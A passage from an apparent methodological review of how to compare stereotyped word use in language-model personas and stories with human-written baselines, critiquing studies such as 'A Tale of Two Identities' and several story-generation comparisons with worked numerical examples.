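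With four cells, the choice of constant can even reverse the conclusion. If people never used "heritage" about the comparison group, the counts for 10,000 words per cell would be 40, 4, 6 and 0. Adding 1 to each gives a ratio of ratios of 1.17, adding 0.5 gives 0.69, and adding 0.1 gives 0.16. None of these supports a conclusion about the word, so the researcher needs more human text or a total for the whole theme.

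When people describe themselves, the human text for each group comes from different writers, so differences in their styles affect the ratio of ratios. Suppose a model uses "additionally" 10 times per 10,000 words about both Black and White people, while Black writers use it once and White writers twice. The model's Black-to-White ratio is 1, the human ratio is 0.5, and the ratio of ratios is 2. The model uses the word equally for both groups, but the result is above 1 because it doesn't reproduce a difference in how the two sets of people write. Researchers can recognize this by checking the model's own ratio before interpreting the ratio of ratios.

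Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compared participants' unaided writing with drafts that a language model had written for them. The drafts were closer in style to the writing of non-Hispanic White participants than to that of the others. The difference was large (1.08 standard deviations), but the paper warns that the measure of style may be unreliable for small groups of people.

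Individuals vary a great deal even within one profession. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared the grammar of 12 *New York Times* writers with that of six models from 2023 in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. The writers differed more from one another than from the models. A cell of human text from only a dozen writers may therefore differ from another cell because of individual variation rather than the group.

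*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for human variation by dividing the difference between models and people by the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human text. A study of word use can do something similar by repeating Kilgarriff's random split with the writers from one group. Having the same people write about both groups removes much of the problem, though at least some of them will write as outsiders.

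If people answered a prompt without an identity label and the model answered one with a label, every model text differs from every human text in both writer and prompt. A random effect for the prompt cannot separate the effects of writer and prompt, because the two always change together in the data. The regression can only adjust for differences between prompts that both people and models answered.

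### Counting only descriptive words

Many researchers try to exclude style by counting only adjectives, or only words that describe a person. This removes some of the style words, since two thirds of those Kobak and colleagues identified were verbs, such as "delves", and only 14 percent were adjectives. But style also affects adjective use. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models contained 33 percent more adjectives than essays people wrote alone.

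Dividing by the number of adjectives instead of the number of words corrects for this. Suppose that in every 10,000 words, people write 900 adjectives, 9 of which are "graceful", and a model writes 1,200, 12 of which are "graceful". The word makes up 1 percent of the adjectives in both. But the correction also hides any tendency to describe one group with more adjectives than another, as when a model might fill women's personas with adjectives and men's with actions.

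Counting only adjectives discards other evidence too. It would remove "hijab", "braids", "martial arts" and "worked hard", which are among the distinctive words that Cheng and colleagues found in personas and stories. The restriction is most useful as a second analysis, to check whether a result depends on verbs and function words.

### Making people and models write alike

Asking a model to write like a person does not remove its own style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated particular people's reviews, but each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster when mapped by similarity. Nieth and colleagues gave their models up to three human examples, which helped in some cases but never brought a model within the range of human variation.

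The opposite approach is to have a model rewrite the human texts, so that both sides share its style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did this for another purpose in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, and their results show that such a control would also remove some signs of the writer's gender. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts by people whose gender, age and other traits they knew. The meaning changed little, according to an automatic measure of similarity, but programs trained on the originals were worse at recognizing the writer's gender in the polished versions. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.694 to 0.623, where random guessing would score 0.495.

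The rewriting shrank some differences between men and women more than others. In the originals, men used fewer negative emotion words than women, by 0.25 standard deviations, but after rewriting the difference was 0.09 and no longer significant. A difference in words about social life shrank only from 0.36 to 0.28. A study that rewrote its human texts would lose more of the human gap for some words than for others. If people's ratio for "heritage" fell from 3 to 1.5, the ratio of ratios would double from 3.33 to 6.67, and the model would appear to exaggerate twice as much.

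The ratio of ratios can also understate bias. A model that recognizes the writer's group from the text may add its own stereotypes while polishing it. If this raised people's ratio for "heritage" to 10, the ratio of ratios would be 1 and the results would not show the real bias.

Machine translation is a milder alternative. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence of model text into Japanese and back. When a feature became rarer after the round trip, they concluded that the model had chosen it over another way of saying the same thing. Applying the round trip to all four cells would remove some of the differences in phrasing between people and models. But translation tends to replace unusual words with common ones. If "petite" comes back as "small", the description keeps its literal meaning but loses the connotation that made it a possible stereotype.

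### Comparing base and chat-tuned models

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Much of a model's writing style seems to come from the tuning. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical features at nearly human rates, while the tuned versions differed much more from human writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) summarizes work by Juzek and Ward, who likewise concluded that tuning on human preferences is the most likely source of overused words such as "delve". Tuning can also remove habits. In a small test for *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in ten essays and the tuned version produced none.

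A researcher could compare the tuned model's texts with the base model's instead of with human ones, but this would measure only what tuning changed. Both models learn from the same web text, so any stereotype that the base model picked up there would appear in both sets of texts and cancel out. The advantage is that base-model texts are easy to generate in large numbers, which would solve the problem of cells with too few human texts.

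The base model is more informative as an addition to the human baseline. Suppose a base model uses "heritage" 12 times per 10,000 words about the target group and 3 times about the comparison group. Its ratio is 4, compared with 3 for people and 10 for the tuned model. The total exaggeration of 3.33 is the product of a factor of 1.33 between people and the base model and a factor of 2.5 between the base model and the tuned one, so most of it would have arisen during tuning.

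Base models often do not follow instructions, so researchers cannot always give them the same prompt that people answered. Clark and colleagues gave their base models the assignment followed by the word "Essay:" and let them continue the text. Outside researchers have no access to base versions of many commercial models, including the GPT models that Reinhart and colleagues tested.

### Testing words with no link to any group

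Researchers can also calculate the ratio of ratios for words that should be unrelated to the groups, such as "additionally", "crucial" or "the". If style affects both groups equally, these control words should have ratios close to 1. Their spread shows how large a ratio can arise from chance and ordinary differences between writers. If 95 percent of the control words fall between 0.6 and 1.7, for example, "heritage", at 3.33, is well outside that range. The control words should be about as frequent as the words under study, because the ratios of rarer words vary more.

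Common function words are useful here because they occur often and are also part of a model's register. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that most of the models it tested used "the" and "of" less often than people when rewriting scientific abstracts. Kobak and colleagues' style words are another source, though a list from biomedical abstracts will not cover everything typical of personas.

If the control words centre on 1.5 instead of 1, the model's style is stronger in texts about the target group. Dividing by 1.5 lowers the result for "heritage" to 2.2. But this correction may also remove some of the bias being measured. A model that writes plainly about White men and ornately about Asian women is treating them differently, and ornate prose may make a person seem exotic. The published findings should therefore include the uncorrected result and the size of the shift.

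Control words should not suggest any particular group. "Vibrant" and "intricate" would be poor choices even though they look like typical model vocabulary, because they would raise the apparent level of style for Latina and Middle Eastern women and hide part of the stereotyped portrayal. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the control words before calculating any ratios, and by having the same raters who judge the stereotyped words confirm that the control words suggest no group.

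## Racial self-descriptions by people and by three models

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States to describe themselves, then had three language models answer the same questions as imagined people with the same backgrounds. They conclude that the models put race at the centre of minority personas and fill them with culturally coded words, a pattern they call "algorithmic othering". According to a Penn State news article, *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, the models also used stereotyped language about minority groups more than people did. The study is well suited to testing that claim because it has human and model text for five racial groups, while *Marked Personas* had human text for only two, but the people and the models did not get the same prompt.

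### 126 people and 72 model texts for each

The researchers recruited 141 people on Prolific and asked them six questions about themselves in general, their aspirations, their defining traits, their average day, their values and their skills. They told participants not to use AI and disabled copying and pasting. They then removed 15 people whose answers were flagged as AI-written by GPTZero, a detection program. GPTZero relies on the writing itself, so this step may have made the human text look less like model text than it should.

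That left 126 people and 756 texts. Of the participants, 28 were Black, 26 were Asian, 23 were White, 22 were American Indian or Alaska Native, 21 were Hispanic or Latino, and six were multiracial or chose another category.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, all from 2024, then answered the six questions as a counterpart of each participant. Each model did this at four levels of detail: race only; race and age; race, age and gender; and a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 72 model texts per participant, for a total of 1,512 personas and 9,072 texts.

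### Did anyone write 500 words?

According to the paper, participants were instructed to write at least 500 words per question. Six such answers would total 3,000 words, and the survey had a 30-minute limit, so participants would have had to write 100 words a minute. Few people can type that fast, let alone compose at that speed, so most answers must have been much shorter.

An earlier version of the paper, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues posted in May 2025, includes the survey form. "Min. 500 Words" appears only once on the form, above all six questions, so participants may have read it as a total for all six answers, or about 83 words each. The one human answer quoted in that version is 65 words long, though it may be an excerpt. Neither version reports the actual lengths of the answers.

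At 83 words per answer, the Asian participants wrote about 13,000 words and the White participants about 11,500, each roughly half of what the invented "heritage" example needed for an even chance of detecting a threefold exaggeration. At 500 words per answer, they would have written 78,000 and 69,000 words, which would be enough. The models had a different length target, "a full paragraph of 5-6 sentences or more".

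### Tf-idf lists for each kind of writer

The first word analysis lists about 15 top words by tf-idf for each racial group, separately for people and models. For Black personas, the models' list includes "african", "atlanta", "resilience" and "vibrant", while the Black participants' list includes "people", "like", "work" and "time".

Differences between those two lists can reflect the models' general style as well as their portrayal of Black people. "Community" and "personal" are on the models' list for Black personas and not on the participants' list, but they are also on the models' list for White personas, so they look like general habits. "Old" is on both model lists, probably from phrases such as "52-year-old". "Resilience" and "atlanta" are better candidates for a racial portrayal, since neither is on the models' list for White personas.

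The human lists contain hardly any information about race. Eleven of the 13 words on the White participants' list are also on the Black participants' list. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues take this as a sign that people describe themselves in less racial terms. But words as common as "like" and "things" would outrank almost any specific word. Even if five of the 26 Asian participants had mentioned being Korean, "Korean" would have had little chance of reaching the top 15. The published paper's introduction says that "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") are absent from the human responses, but the lists show only that they are not among the top words.

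### Log-odds lists against White texts

The second analysis uses the log-odds method from *Fightin' Words*, with White texts as the comparison group. The paper does not explain how it applies the method to the human texts, but presumably it compares each group's answers with those of the White participants. If so, habits that affect a writer's texts about every group mostly cancel out, and the analysis comes much closer to a four-cell design.

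| Group | Six of the models' marked words | Six of people's marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Black | jazz, music, justice, resilience, atlanta, african | tech, career, analytical, skills, friends, home |
| Asian | kimchi, immigrant, parents, expectations, heritage, asian | anime, games, math, student, language, patient |
| White | hiking, midwest, town, honesty, pretty, husband | children, husband, house, southern, big, we |

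The White lists must come from some other comparison, which the paper does not describe. "Pretty" is probably the adverb, as in "pretty straightforward".

Some of the models' words repeat the label, but the rest still form a recognizable picture of each group, with jazz and justice for Black personas and immigrant parents and kimchi for Asian ones. The human lists are more miscellaneous, though they also include familiar images. A reader might well have called "math" and "anime" stereotypes if they had been on the models' list for Asian personas, but they came from people describing themselves. Possibly only two or three people used them, since one enthusiast among just 26 writers could put a word on the list.

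The same clustering affects the model lists. With full profiles, the marked words for White personas include "bakery", "editor", "advisor" and "husband". These look like details of particular participants, whose jobs and relationship status were in the prompt. A single baker would account for 18 full-profile texts, so "bakery" may reflect one person's job rather than how models portray White people. "Husband" is the only word on both the human and the model list for the same group, and it appears on the models' White list only when the prompt includes relationship status.

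The model column also draws on 12 times as many texts per group as the human column. If the texts were equally long and a word separated two groups equally well in both sources, its z-score would be about 3.5 times as high in the model text. In *Marked Pedagogies*, the share of significant words among the top 20 levelled off at about 90 percent with 300 texts per condition and reached 100 percent with 600. The five human groups here have between 126 and 168 texts each, and each person wrote six.

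The prior may widen the imbalance. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used each word's count in "the full corpus" as its prior. If that corpus includes the model texts, the words that models overuse get the largest priors, even in comparisons between groups of people, and the method would be least able to detect differences in how those groups use these words. Suppose Asian participants used "heritage" 12 times in 10,000 words and White participants used it twice in 10,000 words (invented counts). The z-score is 2.35 without a prior and 0.16 with a prior of 2,000 uses in 900,000 words from the models' texts.

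Researchers could fix much of this with the existing data. They could analyze one model and one prompt setting at a time, so that both sources have the same number of texts. They could also use a small prior, resample whole participants rather than single texts, and report the ratios beside the words.

### Sentiment and diversity

VADER, which uses a word list and rules, and RoBERTa, a neural network, scored how positive the texts were from −1 to 1. The researchers also used Sentence-BERT to measure diversity, the average distance in meaning between texts about the same group. The table gives the models' figure first and people's second. The sentiment scores are from the 2025 version, and the diversity scores are for prompts that gave only race.

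| Group | VADER | RoBERTa | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 1.684 / 1.917 |
| Black | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 1.388 / 1.878 |
| Asian | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 1.110 / 1.857 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.48 | 1.190 / 1.974 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 1.101 / 1.905 |

The models wrote more positively than people about every group, including White people. Prama and colleagues found the same pattern in Bangladesh, so it is probably general. VADER may exaggerate the difference because it adds up word scores before fitting the total into its scale, so a longer positive text scores higher.

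Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say that the excess is most pronounced for minority groups such as Hispanic people, and interpret it as "benevolent bias". On VADER, the excess is 0.20 for Hispanic personas and 0.10 for White ones, but most of that difference comes from the human answers. Hispanic participants' answers scored 0.07 lower than White participants', while the models' Hispanic personas scored only 0.03 higher than their White ones. For Asian personas, the excess is the same as for White personas on VADER and smaller on RoBERTa. The sentiment scores are therefore poor evidence that the models flatter minorities in particular, though they do show that a filter for hostile language would miss most of these marked words.

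The models' texts about Asian personas scored 0.574 lower on diversity than those about White personas, while the gap between Asian and White participants was only 0.060. Neither a general tendency to write repetitive text nor the use of prompts that specified only a race can explain this, because both would affect the White personas too. Lee, Montgomery and Lai had found greater uniformity in an older model's texts about Asian Americans, but had no human text to compare them with.

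The low diversity score suggests that the Asian personas repeat one portrait with small changes. A word list cannot show this, because the same ten marked words could come from ten quite different portraits.

The units of the diversity score are unclear. The printed formula averages one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. With more than a hundred texts, that average cannot rise much above 1, yet the scores reach 1.974, so they must have been rescaled. If the rescaling was the same for every group, the comparison still holds, but the size of the gap has no obvious meaning. The paper also reports higher "novelty" for minority personas as evidence that models make the groups too different. Novelty is calculated from the distance between a group's diversity and that of all the texts together, and it ranks the models' five groups in exactly the reverse order of diversity, so this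 is largely the same finding.

More detailed prompts raised the overall diversity of the models' texts from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with a full profile, about a third of the way to the human figure of 1.910. The paper reports diversity by group only for prompts that gave race alone, so the gap between White and Asian personas could be smaller when the prompt also includes the persona's job and age.

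### What the prompt can explain

The participants had reported their race, age, occupation and relationship status a few minutes before writing, but their writing prompt was only "Please describe yourself", with no instruction to write about race. The models received a race label followed by the instruction "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." When race is the only detail given about the persona, a model can hardly follow that instruction without writing about race.

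In an example of this effect from the 2025 version, a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects wrote about her five children, her voluntary work and her impaired immune system. GPT-4o, given her full profile, wrote that "one of my most defining traits is resilience" and described often being the only woman and person of colour in the room. The prompt contained her race, sex, age and job, but not her children or her illness, so the model had no way to know what she considered important. The two excerpts may also answer different questions. The table presents both as replies to "Please describe yourself", but GPT-4o's wording better fits the question about defining traits.

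This objection does not apply to the differences between groups within the model text. Under race-only prompts, the instructions for White and Asian personas, including the demand to reflect the persona strongly, were identical except for the label. The models wrote about hiking and small towns for White personas and about heritage and immigrant parents for Asian personas. The label must have caused that difference and the difference in diversity, and no human text is needed to show this.

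The claim that racial portrayals persist when the model has a full profile also survives, though more for some groups than for others.

| Group | Among the top ten with race only | Among the top ten with a full profile |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | land, ancestors, traditions, stories | land, ancestor, traditions, heritage |
| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, arroz, tamales | abuela, roots, mexico, vibrant |
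| Black | resilience, atlanta, strength, justice | resilience, hustle, grinding, music |
| Asian | heritage, blend, balancing, worlds | korean, hr, physicians, students |

For American Indian personas, the extra detail changed little. For Asian personas, words about work replaced much of the language about living between two cultures. "Mexico" may repeat the nationality in the prompt, but "Korean" is harder to explain that way because it was already a marked word when the prompt gave only race and age.

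Pooling the models also hides differences between them. For Black personas, only Gemini's list includes "hustle" and "grinding", and only GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's include "resilience". For Asian personas, Gemini's list includes "kdrama" and "boba", while GPT-4o's includes "fusion" and "diversity".

The data do not support the claim, as stated, that models stereotype more than people. The models used racial language more heavily than people did, but this could be due to the models, the label, or the instruction to reflect the persona strongly, and the data cannot separate these. The same problem weakens the diversity result as a comparison with people. Asian participants told to reflect an Asian identity strongly might also have converged on family and heritage, while White participants given the equivalent instruction might have had no such common theme.

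### The condition that would settle it

A new study could randomly assign half of the participants to the models' version of the prompt, which would state the participant's race and give the same instruction to reflect it strongly. The invented rates of "heritage" per 10,000 words below show how this could change the conclusion.

| Writer and prompt | Asian | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 2 | 1 | 2 |
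| People, label and instruction | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Model, label and instruction | 40 | 4 | 10 |

The model appears to exaggerate the difference between the groups fivefold compared with people who saw no label, but it exaggerates the difference by a factor of 1.7 compared with people who had the same prompt. If the ratio for people with a label had stayed at 2, the prompt would not be the explanation, and the original conclusion would stand.

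The models should also answer from full profiles with race removed. Any words that still separated the groups, such as "husband" or "bakery", would come from the participants' other characteristics.

*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) compared essays by 30,000 university applicants with two sets of model essays, one written from the essay question alone and the other with the applicant's demographic details added. Both sets differed clearly from the human essays and were more similar to each other than to human writing. Adding demographic details introduced words such as "Asian" and "parent", but "community" and "resilience" appeared either way. Removing the identity label would therefore probably reduce the racial vocabulary in the personas without making the models write like people. The study also suggests that models use "resilience" more than people do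 partly because of their general style, even though the models in *A Tale of Two Identities* used the word more for Black personas than for White ones.

Wang and colleagues asked people, among other questions, what life was like as a member of their own group, and the answers are a partial substitute for human self-descriptions. Counting "heritage" and "resilience" in them would give some idea of how people write when race is the topic, but describing life in a society is a different task from describing oneself.

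### Newer models and other baselines

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) matched two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to real survey respondents and measured how much a person's profile determined the answers. The profile accounted for 19 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 62 percent for Gemini and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini on the same scale, or 2.4 to 3.2 times as much. The models relied most on the part of the profile closest in meaning to the question.

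These results are survey answers, not word use, and the profiles included personal values, which affected the models' answers more than people's. But they fit the idea that models rely too much on whatever personal details a prompt includes. If so, prompts that give only a person's race will produce the portraits most focused on race, and adding the person's values may change those portraits more than adding age or gender. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) takes a related approach by basing personas on human data. Its personas did better than default prompting on a large set of social and behavioural questions, though this also tested answers, not word use.

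Another way to reduce the mismatch is to have people invent personas as well. For *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), ten specialists in human-computer interaction, none with deep experience of the task, each wrote a persona, and participants compared these with ten written by AI. The participants found the AI personas clearer and more informative, but also significantly more positive and more stereotypical. Both sides described imaginary people, so the result cannot come from comparing invention with self-description. Ten personas on each side are too few to show which racial groups the models stereotype more than people do.

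## Stories written by people and models from shared prompts

A persona prompt names the group to portray, but a story prompt often leaves that choice to the writer. Someone continuing a story about an inventor must decide whether the inventor is a man or a woman, and perhaps their race and age. Researchers can therefore measure both *casting* (how often members of a group appear) and *description* (which words the writer uses for them). Some story prompts, such as those in *StereoTales*, do name a group but still let the writer choose who the other characters are.

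### Casting and description

A model can write about women more often and still describe them in stereotyped ways. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. On average, women appeared more often than men, and more often than they do in those jobs according to US labour statistics. Trades such as plumbing and carpentry were an exception. Words about empathy, nurturing and looks were still distinctive of the women, but family words were more distinctive of the men, a reversal of an older pattern.

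If a developer raises the share of stories about women without changing how the model describes women, readers see more stereotyped descriptions. Suppose a model calls the heroine "graceful" in a fifth of its stories about women. Raising the number of these stories from 30 to 60 in every 100 raises the number that call her graceful from 6 to 12, although a list of marked words would look the same.

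Studying which characters appear in stories requires a human baseline as much as studying how they are described. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) compared the characters in model-written stories with the US population. It reports that names associated with minority races were 33 to 78 percent less common than their share of the population would predict, and that fewer than 3 percent of the stories showed a non-heterosexual romance. But human writers don't choose characters in proportion to the census either, so we cannot tell from these figures whether models leave out more people than human writers do.

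Differences in plot can look like differences in how a model describes men and women. In a hypothetical example, a model uses "brave" 20 times per 10,000 words in war stories and 5 times in family stories, whether the hero is a man or a woman. War stories make up 60 percent of its text about men and 20 percent of its text about women, and the rest are family stories. The overall rates for "brave" are then 14 for men and 8 for women, a ratio of 1.75, even though the model describes men and women identically within each genre. Putting men in war stories more often may well be a stereotype, but a list of distinctive adjectives would wrongly suggest that the model gives men and women different traits.

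### How closely the prompts match

Five studies compare model stories with human ones, and none gave people and models exactly the same task. In the earliest, *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (2021), Lucy and Bamman had GPT-3 continue single sentences from contemporary fiction. For *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024), Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz gave GPT-3.5 the story ideas that Reddit users post for one another. In *Experimental narratives* (2023), Beguš asked crowdworkers and GPT models to continue a story in which someone falls in love with an artificial human.

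The two newest studies are from 2026. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh) studies very short stories about talking animals. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues) compares how people and models construct their protagonists.

| Study | Human text | What the models received | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy and Bamman | Excerpts from 402 books | One sentence from the book | The novelist knew the rest of the book |
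| Huang and colleagues | 272,600 Reddit stories | The Reddit prompt, a 500-word target and an instruction to win upvotes | People got only the prompt |
| Beguš | 250 stories by crowdworkers | The same short prompt | Only people got a length requirement |
| Finkley and colleagues | 1,327 survey answers | A nearly identical opening line | People saw one of the four settings and a cover story about the study |
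| Brei and colleagues | 200 Reddit stories | A prompt that Llama 70B wrote from the finished story | People never saw the prompt |

The design by Beguš comes closest to a shared prompt. The crowdworkers wrote in June 2019, before they had access to chatbots, so their stories don't include the AI-written answers found in newer collections. The Reddit stories that Huang and colleagues used also predate chatbots, since they come from a collection published in 2018. However, GPT-3.5 may have been trained on that collection, which could make its stories more like the human ones.

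Brei and colleagues collected finished human stories, had Llama 70B write a prompt to fit each one, and gave those prompts to the models. This keeps the themes similar, but each prompt depends on which details of the story Llama included. The human authors never had to follow these prompts, so they and the models were not doing the same task.

### Whom people and models cast

In the animal study, six models completed a line in which an animal, such as a bear or a rabbit, says it must go somewhere. The answers could be up to three sentences long. Finkley and colleagues recorded only the pronouns used for the animal and compared 23,800 model stories with answers from readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet.

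| Stories | "He" | "She" | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river setting | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Models, river setting | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| Models, all four settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a feminine animal. That figure comes from comparing all the model stories with human answers about a river. In the river stories alone, the models were still nearly five times less likely to imagine a feminine animal, but they also used "he" less often than people did. The models mostly used "it" instead of "she". Among the animals given a gender, 92 percent of the models' and 75 percent of people's were masculine.

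The near absence of "she" is enough to show that the models favour masculine animals. The survey shows that people do too, by about three to one, and that the models exaggerate this preference. The models' average combines very different rates. Across all settings, GPT-5.1 used "he" in 65.2 percent of its stories and OLMo 3 in 11.5 percent. The comparison also relies on answers from readers of one website, who responded for a chance to win merchandise.

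Beguš found the opposite pattern for human characters. GPT-4 made the inventor a woman in 21 of its 40 stories, while only 10 percent of the crowdworkers did. A quarter of GPT-4's stories featured a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3 percent of the human ones. GPT-3.5 wrote no same-sex relationships and left the gender of many characters unspecified, as it was in the prompt.

These numbers are small, and the 40 stories were not fully independent, since one continued the plot of the previous story. Eight of GPT-4's ten same-sex relationships also came from one of the two prompts. Still, the difference in female inventors is too large to dismiss. Finkley and colleagues suggest that models might write female inventors but not female bears because developers have probably adjusted how models assign gender to people in various occupations, but have probably not thought about animals. The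 two studies used different models three years apart, so they cannot test this explanation.

The comparison in *Experimental narratives* is much less even for race. The crowdworkers answered about 30 follow-up questions, including optional ones about their characters' race, and the models did not. Very few human stories mentioned physical characteristics or a culture, and none of the 80 GPT stories mentioned race. The greater racial diversity that Beguš reports for the human characters therefore comes mainly from the questionnaire.

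When Beguš later asked GPT-4 about the characters in one story, it made a woman half Irish and half African and linked her African side to "strong resilience in the face of societal judgement and adversity". This is one answer to a leading question, but it shows how a stereotype can be missing from a story just because the story does not mention race.

### Is the gender gap in description larger in model stories?

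The Reddit stories allow the most detailed answer because there are so many of them. Huang and colleagues had about two GPT-3.5 stories and three human ones for each of 97,219 prompts. They scored the protagonists as follows:

1. A program grouped the words that refer to the same character, such as a name and the pronouns that stand for it. The character with the most mentions counted as the protagonist.
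2. The protagonist's pronouns determined whether the story was in the first, second or third person. In third-person stories, they also determined the protagonist's gender.
3. COMET, a model that makes commonsense inferences, listed attributes that each sentence implied about the protagonist.
4. Word lists and a measure of similarity in meaning turned these attributes into scores on six dimensions. Valence runs from negative to positive, arousal from passive to active, and dominance from weak to in control. Power is close to dominance but uses a different word list. The other two measure how strongly the attributes relate to physical appearance and to intellect.
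5. The researchers rescaled each dimension so that 0 is the average of all stories, human and model, and 1 is one standard deviation.

The table gives the average scores for third-person stories, with male protagonists listed before female ones. Each gap is the female score minus the male score.

| Dimension | People: male / female | GPT-3.5: male / female | People's gap | GPT-3.5's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
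| Valence | −0.43 / −0.38 | 0.34 / 0.47 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Arousal | 0.30 / 0.22 | −0.24 / −0.37 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Dominance | −0.47 / −0.53 | 0.45 / 0.37 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.38 / −0.45 | 0.39 / 0.24 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.33 / −0.13 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.02 / −0.06 | −0.09 / −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The gap between male and female protagonists has the same direction in both sources on all six dimensions, and GPT-3.5's is always larger. For valence and power, it is more than twice the human gap. For dominance, the two gaps differ by only 0.02, which rounding alone could produce. Huang and colleagues describe the biases of people and GPT-3.5 as similar. They tested whether male and female protagonists differ within each source, but not whether the gap differs between sources.

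GPT-3.5's heroines score −0.13 on appearance, lower than both the heroines (0.36) and the heroes (0.22) in stories written by people. GPT-3.5's stories put less emphasis on everyone's looks, but the gap between women and men is larger than in the human stories.

The wider gaps may come from the plots in the prompts rather than from how GPT-3.5 describes men and women. When a prompt already had a male or female character, GPT-3.5 usually kept that gender, while people changed it more often. GPT-3.5's heroines therefore come more heavily from prompts about women, and its heroes from prompts about men. If the prompts about men involve more battles, GPT-3.5's heroes will seem more active and powerful. People's gaps would be smaller because they mixed the genders more within each kind of plot.

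Comparing male and female protagonists within the same prompt would remove much of this problem. With only two model stories per prompt, few prompts will have one of each, but a researcher could easily generate more stories. Until someone does this, the table is suggestive evidence of exaggeration by an old model.

COMET could also contribute to the gaps if it infers different attributes from a sentence about "she" than from the same sentence about "he". Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the verbs and adjectives attached to the protagonist. Female protagonists again had higher valence and appearance scores and lower arousal and dominance scores, so COMET did not create the general pattern.

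The table leaves out first-person stories because "I" does not reveal the narrator's gender. People often wrote such stories in response to first- and second-person prompts. Their first-person narrators scored 0.13 on intellect, higher than their third-person heroes or heroines, while GPT-3.5's scored −0.11, between its heroes and heroines. In every narrative voice, GPT-3.5's protagonists were more positive, less active and more in control than people's, which fits the cheerful tone of model text in other studies.

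The Reddit writers' own gender could affect the human gap too. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports that, in human-written fiction, male authors gave male characters physical attributes with weaker feminine associations than female authors did, while both described female characters similarly. A baseline written mostly by men may therefore have a wider gap than one written mostly by women.

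### The same opening with a different pronoun

Lucy and Bamman held the prompt constant while the character's gender varied. Their opening sentences contained a character's name but no gendered pronoun, and GPT-3 wrote five continuations of each. The same character was sometimes "she" in one continuation and "he" in another. These cases produced 7,334 stories, which they arranged in pairs with the same opening and protagonists of different genders.

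They used a topic model to measure how much of each story dealt with subjects such as family or war. The table gives the average share for female protagonists minus the share for male ones, in percentage points.

| Topic | All GPT-3 stories | Pairs with the same opening |
|---|---|---|
| Family | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Physical appearance | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| War | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Politics | −0.8 | −0.3 |

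About half of the family gap disappears in the pairs, so much of it probably came from the openings. The gap in physical appearance hardly changes, and the words attached to female protagonists in the pairs still scored higher on appearance and lower on power. But the pairs control only the opening, so the plot could still account for the hero's power if GPT-3 turned one continuation into a war story.

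The pairs have no human counterpart, because a book continues each sentence only once. For the full set, Lucy and Bamman found that the gender differences in topics correlated at 0.84 between GPT-3 and the books. This shows that the same topics lean towards women or men in both, but the correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, and would be the same if every gap were twice as large in GPT-3's stories. For appearance and power, the gaps between women and men were about as large in the books as in GPT-3's stories.

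The result for intellect was the opposite of the one in the Reddit stories. Lucy and Bamman found the highest intellect scores for female characters, with no significant difference in the pairs, while Huang and colleagues found slightly lower scores for women. The two studies used different stories and different word lists for intellect. The intellect gap is poor evidence of a stereotype because it changes direction between the studies, but they agree on appearance and power.

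### Why diverse casting and stereotyped description can coexist

GPT-4's many female inventors are consistent with these findings. In the GPT stories Beguš collected, the inventors were brilliant and obsessive whatever their gender. The artificial humans differed more by gender. The table shows how often the stories gave them each attribute.

| Attribute | Female artificial humans | Male artificial humans |
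|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 21 | 21 |
| Beauty | 19 | 3 |
| Grace | 8 | 2 |
| Kindness | 6 | 2 |

The stories contained more female than male artificial humans, so raw counts exaggerate the contrast between them. Comparing mentions of beauty with mentions of intelligence roughly corrects for this. Beauty came up almost as often as intelligence for the female characters, but only a seventh as often for the male ones. So a model can cast women in half of the leading roles and still describe women as beautiful far more often than men.

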